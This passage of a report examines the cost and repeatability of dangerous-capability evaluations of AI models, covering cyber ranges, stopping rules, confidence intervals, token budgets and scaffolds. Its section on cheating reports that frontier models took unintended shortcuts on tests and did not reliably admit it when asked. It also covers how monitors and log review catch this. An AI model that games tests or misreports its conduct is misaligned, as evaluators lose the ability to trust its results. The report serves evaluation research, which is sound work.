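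According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect on cost. Suppose a test takes six months and $1 million to build, and $5,000 to run on each model. When construction starts, the test is just hard enough for the best models. It saturates once models can complete tasks 16 times as long, which takes four doublings of task length. Once the test is ready, the evaluators run it on one new model each month.

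| Invented case | Months of use | Models tested | Building cost per model | Total per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every 8 months | 26 | 26 | $38,500 | $43,500 |
| Capability doubles every 4.7 months | About 13 | 13 | $76,900 | $81,900 |
| The third model solves the test completely | 3 | 3 | $333,300 | $338,300 |

The faster doubling time nearly doubles the cost of each result. If computing were free, the cost would fall by only $5,000 per model. Finishing construction three months sooner at the same price would leave time to test about 16 models and reduce the total cost to $67,500 per model.

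Zero Energy may be closer to the third case. AISI's first published results covered three models, two of which succeeded in every completed run. AISI can still use the range to compare those two by cost and time, but no model can achieve a higher success rate. Infosecurity Magazine quotes AISI as saying it has built "a series of harder ranges" since testing Mythos Preview in April. Each replacement adds to the total cost of building ranges.

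A saturated test can still be useful for weaker models. AISI spread the cost of The Last Ones further by using it to study open-weight models after the best closed models had completed it. The formula also gives equal weight to every result. One result that justifies delaying a dangerous release could be worth the whole cost of building the test, even if the test never distinguishes another pair of models.

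### Ways to economise

Evaluators can use questions as a first screen and run a whole-task test only on models that pass. Ilott and Leung describe AISI's automated questions as a "quick read" alongside slower methods. A screen saves money if the share of models it excludes is larger than its cost divided by the cost of the full test. For example, a screen that costs $200 per model has to exclude more than 4% of models if the full test costs $5,000 to run. The saving is much larger before an uplift trial, which needs new participants for each model. But screening saves nothing on the strongest models if they all pass.

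An evaluator who screens out a model gets no whole-task result for it. If an evaluator had run The Last Ones only on models that reached ExploitBench's most severe outcome, they would have missed Kimi K3's ability to take over a simulated company. A screen should therefore test something the larger task requires, with a pass mark low enough to let uncertain cases through.

Evaluators can save work by sharing software, even if they don't share their tests. According to AISI's *Blog*, it released Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, in April 2024, dozens of ready-made evaluations that November, and a toolkit for isolated test environments in August 2025. METR replaced its own framework with Inspect in January 2026. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in both frameworks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower in Inspect, probably because the Inspect scaffold suited them slightly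 less well. The effect was small, but METR could measure it only because it still had both systems. If every evaluator used the same framework, a weakness in it could lower everyone's scores without anyone noticing.

Sharing the tasks would save more, but models might train on them. METR releases only a small part of its suite for this reason.

Evaluators can also reuse an environment. Mathur reports two starting points for the next version of Zero Energy, which would give AISI two tests for much less than the cost of building two networks. But both tests would use the same company design, so any oddity in it that suited one model could affect both results.

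Models can also write the tests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents complete harmful tasks, cost $1,224 in model calls for 150 finished items, or $8.16 each. Its builders scored 1,046 candidates to produce them, and 70% of the money went on running the agents under test. The total excludes human labour. *AgentSynth* reports a cost of about $0.60 for each generated computer task. Such methods can supply many short tasks, but they don't replace the specialists who decide whether an imitation network resembles a real one. Models may also be unlikely to invent tasks that expose weaknesses they share with the models under test.

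### Stopping early

Evaluators usually decide before they start how many times to repeat each task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source program that stops repeating tasks when more runs would add little information. It tracks the range in which a model's true performance probably lies, for each task and for groups of tasks, and stops when that range is narrow enough or no longer changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

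In *Knowing When to Stop*, AISI's researchers tried this on a representative evaluation with 2,000 planned runs (200 items, each repeated ten times). Across nine settings, optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. The tests used public benchmarks such as MATH (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (science questions). Whole-task tests seldom have so many runs to remove, and AISI acknowledges that savings may be smaller in evaluations with fewer planned runs, though each avoided run would be worth more.

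In The Last Ones, three of ten runs succeeded. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, that result leaves a 95% range of about 11% to 61% for the true rate. A rule to stop testing once the estimate was precise would not have ended the test before the tenth run.

Simpler stopping rules are riskier. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a feature of Inspect that lets evaluators skip further attempts after consistent results. A model that takes over the network in 30% of attempts will fail its first three about 34% of the time (0.7³), and an evaluator who stopped there would wrongly record it as incapable of the task. optstop partly guards against missing rare successes by requiring more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

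Stopping early also leaves fewer transcripts to read. AISI's July incident involved only 10 of 122 runs, so a rule based only on success rates could have ended the test before some of the most important behaviour appeared. AISI suggests first applying optstop to completed evaluations, then running it alongside full tests to record what it would have stopped. This would show what evidence early stopping would lose before anyone relies on the savings, but it saves no money during the trial.

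### Who can afford to check

Many university groups could pay for ten runs on an existing cyber range. Building the range, keeping it contained and getting access to a suitable model are harder. Outsiders can't switch off a closed model's cyber safeguards without the developer's help. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and a researcher can test DeepSeek V4-Pro for $12, but they still need a range to test it on.

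Large developers can build such tests or hire a company like Irregular. Governments can too, although few have comparable resources. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. If only AISI and a few companies can run the most realistic tests, other researchers have to take much of the evidence on trust, including the testers' judgement of whether a success was genuine.

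Sharing environments between government institutes would reduce this dependence and cost much less than building new ones. A second institute could check the scoring and look for mistakes in the setup, such as Zero Energy's router error. It couldn't tell from the same network whether the result holds on others, so at least some of the money saved would have to go towards a different network.

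## Whether whole-task results can be repeated

Repeating a whole-task result can mean running the same model on the same task again, having another evaluator run the test, or trying the model on another task of the same kind. A result may be repeatable in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a thousand runs on Zero Energy would show precisely how often a model succeeds on that network, but would give very little evidence of how often it would succeed on other companies' networks.

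### Success on the next run

Evaluators often run a long task only about ten times, which leaves a wide range of plausible success rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

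| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer checkpoint of the same model | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The first two intervals overlap widely. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which gave AISI another reason to call it stronger. But these 20 runs don't establish that the completion rate on The Last Ones doubled.

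Evaluators would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. AISI estimated that a run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400 per version, which is little compared with the months of work it takes to build a range.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the threat model. If an attacker can start afresh after every failure, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, that chance is about 69%. But if the first failure would alert the defenders, only the single-run rate matters, and the interval for that rate runs from 11% to 60%, so the uncertainty matters much more.

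Software researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. One combination of model and scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

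The overall score also varied across ten passes through the benchmark with nothing changed. The best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and many claimed improvements are no larger than that.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. This was partly because of small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. For one model, a temperature of zero also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who uses this setting to make a test repeatable may underestimate the model.

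Those were fairly weak open models. More recent studies used different tasks and had mixed results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-operation tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4-Pro three times on 107 problems in operations research, such as scheduling.

| Study and model | Solved every time | Sometimes | Never |
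|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 14 | 33 | 60 |

Astra was by far the most consistent, but this doesn't show that strong models are consistent in general. Any model will look consistent on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for it, and *AgentLens* used a mid-range model to bring out the variation. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are most interested in tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where results vary the most.

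A stable average can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. GLM-5.1's overall score in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, although half of the scenarios changed between pass and fail. When there is only one long task, no other results offset this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a model that scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

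### More runs or more tasks

More runs of a task make the estimate for that task more precise, but they can't show whether the task is typical. Suppose a model's success rate varies between tasks of one kind with standard deviation σ_task, and its results vary between runs of the same task with standard deviation σ_run. If evaluators use *T* tasks and run each one *R* times, the variance of the mean score is

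σ_task²/T + σ_run²/(TR).

Extra runs reduce only the second term. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.3 between tasks and 0.4 between runs. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's average over all tasks of that kind.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 10 runs | 10 | 0.33 |
| 1 task, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.30 |
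| 10 tasks, 1 run each | 10 | 0.16 |
| 4 tasks, 10 runs each | 40 | 0.16 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 100 | 0.10 |

One run on each of ten tasks is much more informative than a thousand runs of one task. This comparison assumes variation between runs at the high end of what Bjarnason and colleagues observed. Their scores over 500 tasks had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.40 for each task on a scale from 0 to 1.

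In practice, a new network costs far more than another run. If a task costs c_task to build and c_run to run once, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest error for the money is

R = (σ_run ÷ σ_task) × √(c_task ÷ c_run).

If we assume that a network costs $100,000 to build and use the median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the calculation gives about 32 runs per network. By this estimate, evaluators who run a network ten times are using too few runs as well as too few networks.

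The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of some defined kind, which nobody can claim for two or three hand-built networks. It also overstates the uncertainty in comparisons between models that attempt the same tasks, because a task that is hard for every model doesn't affect their ranking. A comparison can still mislead if a task happens to suit one model, and AISI had this concern when it compared open and closed models on so few ranges.

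Researchers in education met the same problem decades ago, when American schools began to replace multiple-choice tests with practical ones. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed three sets of results from schoolchildren doing science and mathematics tasks, and two from US Navy and Marine Corps personnel doing parts of their jobs. Trained examiners agreed closely on the marks. The main source of error was that the same person could do well on one task and badly on another, which accounted for 48% to 82% of the variance.

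They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tasks in the test rank people exactly as all possible tasks of that kind would. A single task had a reliability of only 0.12 to 0.32. If one task has reliability ρ, then *n* tasks have

reliability = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

One of the science tests had a single-task reliability of 0.15, which means it would take about 23 tasks to reach 0.80. The other tests needed between 8 and 35. Shavelson and colleagues point out that multiple-choice science tests typically use 40 questions to get a reliable score, so it is unsurprising that practical tests need many tasks too. Running that many is difficult because each practical task costs much more than a question.

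Their explanation needed some correction because most of the people had done each task only once, so a bad result might have reflected a bad day rather than an unsuitable task. A 1999 reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, concluded that both affected the results. People evaluating AI models can separate the two more easily because they can reset a model and repeat the task without it remembering the first attempt.

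AI agents seem to show the same pattern as people. *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of computer-network configuration, generates several versions of each task from a template. Differences between versions of the same template accounted for a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores, though some of this may be variation between runs. A second task built from the same template can therefore produce a different result. AISI's cyber time horizons are vulnerable to this problem for long tasks, because they rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

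### When another evaluator runs the test

Two evaluators can get different results on the same task, and differences in token budget are one of the main reasons. No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who allowed only 10 million would have recorded no successes for a checkpoint that completed the task in 6 of AISI's 10 runs.

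This problem is recent because, as AISI notes, a larger token budget used to make little difference. Models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from failures. Now the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the token limit on its hacking puzzles from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in this length over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

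AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its time horizons because it can't calculate them for the best models without a limit. The low limit makes results comparable over time but understates what an attacker with more money could do. Evaluators can measure both by running models with a high token limit and recording how many tokens each success took, then using those records to work out what the score would have been at any lower limit.

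Scaffolds cause similar disagreements. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks using the same statistical theory as Shavelson and colleagues. The benchmarks' rankings had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 when each model and its scaffold were treated as one system. The reliability fell to between 0.15 and 0.84 when the benchmarks were used to rank the models themselves across different scaffolds.

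Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty about scaffolds would remain. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for rankings across varied tasks. The estimates of scaffold effects are rough because the nine benchmarks that supplied most of the data each had only two or three scaffolds.

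For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the result with the best scaffold is usually a better target than an average over scaffolds, because an attacker will use whichever scaffold works best. If two evaluators get success rates of 20% and 60% with different scaffolds, and the successes are genuine, the 60% result is the better estimate of the danger, and the 20% result shows only how easily an evaluator can miss it.

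The environment can also change between tests, so Irregular compares FrontierCyber results only within a dated snapshot. The model can change too. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different checkpoints with the same name, and an outsider who repeated the test a month later might not have known which checkpoint they were using.

Most outsiders can't repeat these tests, because evaluators keep their best tasks secret and often test versions of a model that the public can't use. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential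 information.

Publishing tasks once they are saturated would let outsiders check old results without spoiling a test still in use. These checks would come too late to affect the release decisions those results informed, but they could show how far to trust the same evaluator's newer results.

### When models cheat

Repeated runs can also all succeed for the wrong reason, such as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor may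 have missed some cases.

When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. That is reassuring, but nobody can count the cases that every reviewer missed.

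Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs but cheats in 10 of those 50. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 44% if they discard them and 50% if they count them as successes. These figures are close enough that the choice might not matter.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, it mattered enormously. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and it calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

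| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates are so far apart because a long time horizon depends on a small number of long tasks. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

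None of the three ways of treating cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be false. An attacker wouldn't care whether a solution broke the rules, but counting cheating as success also credits shortcuts that might not work against a real company, such as exploiting a fault in the evaluator's software. Discarding the runs leaves a distorted sample if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

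METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That was probably reasonable, but the whole-task test contributed little to the judgement. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how much models cheat, so another evaluator might have got different estimates from the same tasks.

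### Logs, fixed versions and repeated runs

A score of 0 or 1 shows none of this, so evaluators increasingly study the logs, which record what the model received, did and produced. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that better test design can't replace log analysis, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, and that analyzing logs costs far less than running more tests.

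Reading the logs can show that a score is too low as well as too high. Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in an airline customer-service benchmark had understated how often the leading agents succeeded five times out of five by nearly 50%. They also list a scoring error that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Repeating either test unchanged would have reproduced the error.

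Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what the analysis is meant to establish. An evaluator looking for rare, destructive actions should flag anything that might be one, because people can check a few false alarms by hand. Estimating how often models cheat requires a monitor with known false-positive and false-negative rates. Log analysis also has reproducibility problems, since two reviewers may disagree about whether a shortcut was allowed. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. If evaluators also published how they classified each run, readers could see how much the result depends on disputed cases.

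Another remedy is to fix, or "pin", every part of the test, including the token budget and the versions of the model, scaffold, prompts and software. If two evaluators then get different results, they can change one part at a time to find the cause. Pinning works best with open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact weights.

Pinning a network also preserves its mistakes. An exact copy of Zero Energy would include the router error and would probably let the same models in again. A pinned network also becomes less realistic as real companies install updates. An evaluator could keep one pinned version for comparisons and a current one for judging present danger, but would then have to run both.

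The simplest remedy is to repeat the runs more times, which is fairly cheap on an existing range. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect a difference worth acting on, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. Partial credit can make a small number of runs more informative. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of what added instructions contribute to agents, gives the example of a nearly correct run that scores 0.7 instead of swinging between 0 and 1. On a cyber range, though, a model that reliably completes 70% of the steps has never reached the database, so evaluators still need the completion rate if the threat model requires the whole attack.

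### What repeats well about questions, and what doesn't

Question sets avoid many of these difficulties because their items and answer keys stay fixed. Their size helps even more. When a score averages separate right-or-wrong answers, its standard error is at most 0.5/√n for *n* questions. WMDP has more than 3,600 questions, so its standard error is less than one percentage point. An evaluator would need thousands of whole tasks, each run once, to reach the same precision.

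The scores still depend partly on the test conditions. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 64,000 to 5 million, and scores rose by an average of 11.9 points. Letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether their last answer was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a much larger token limit made almost no difference. On some question sets, two evaluators can therefore get very different scores from the same questions if they use different token limits or resubmission rules.

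Leaked answers are a worse problem because they produce a wrong result that other evaluators will reproduce. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a question set by itself but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions. Every evaluator who uses the set will get a score of about 68%. Agents with web access can also look answers up, and Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents found the benchmark's own data online. Evaluators can check for leaks with a withheld set of similar questions, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP with 122 unpublished biology questions. A model that has only memorised the public answers should do worse on the withheld set.

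Faulty questions also produce consistent scores. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 95% every time, while one that has memorised the key can score 100%. Such errors matter little when models score 40%, but they can determine how the best models rank when scores are close to the maximum.

Results also depend on the answer format, as the Virology Capabilities Test showed, and on the wording of the question, as Järviniemi and colleagues' study showed. Evaluators can reduce the influence of any one wording by asking each question in several wordings and averaging the results. But if every question uses the same answer format, that format can still raise or lower all the scores together, and adding more questions does not correct this.
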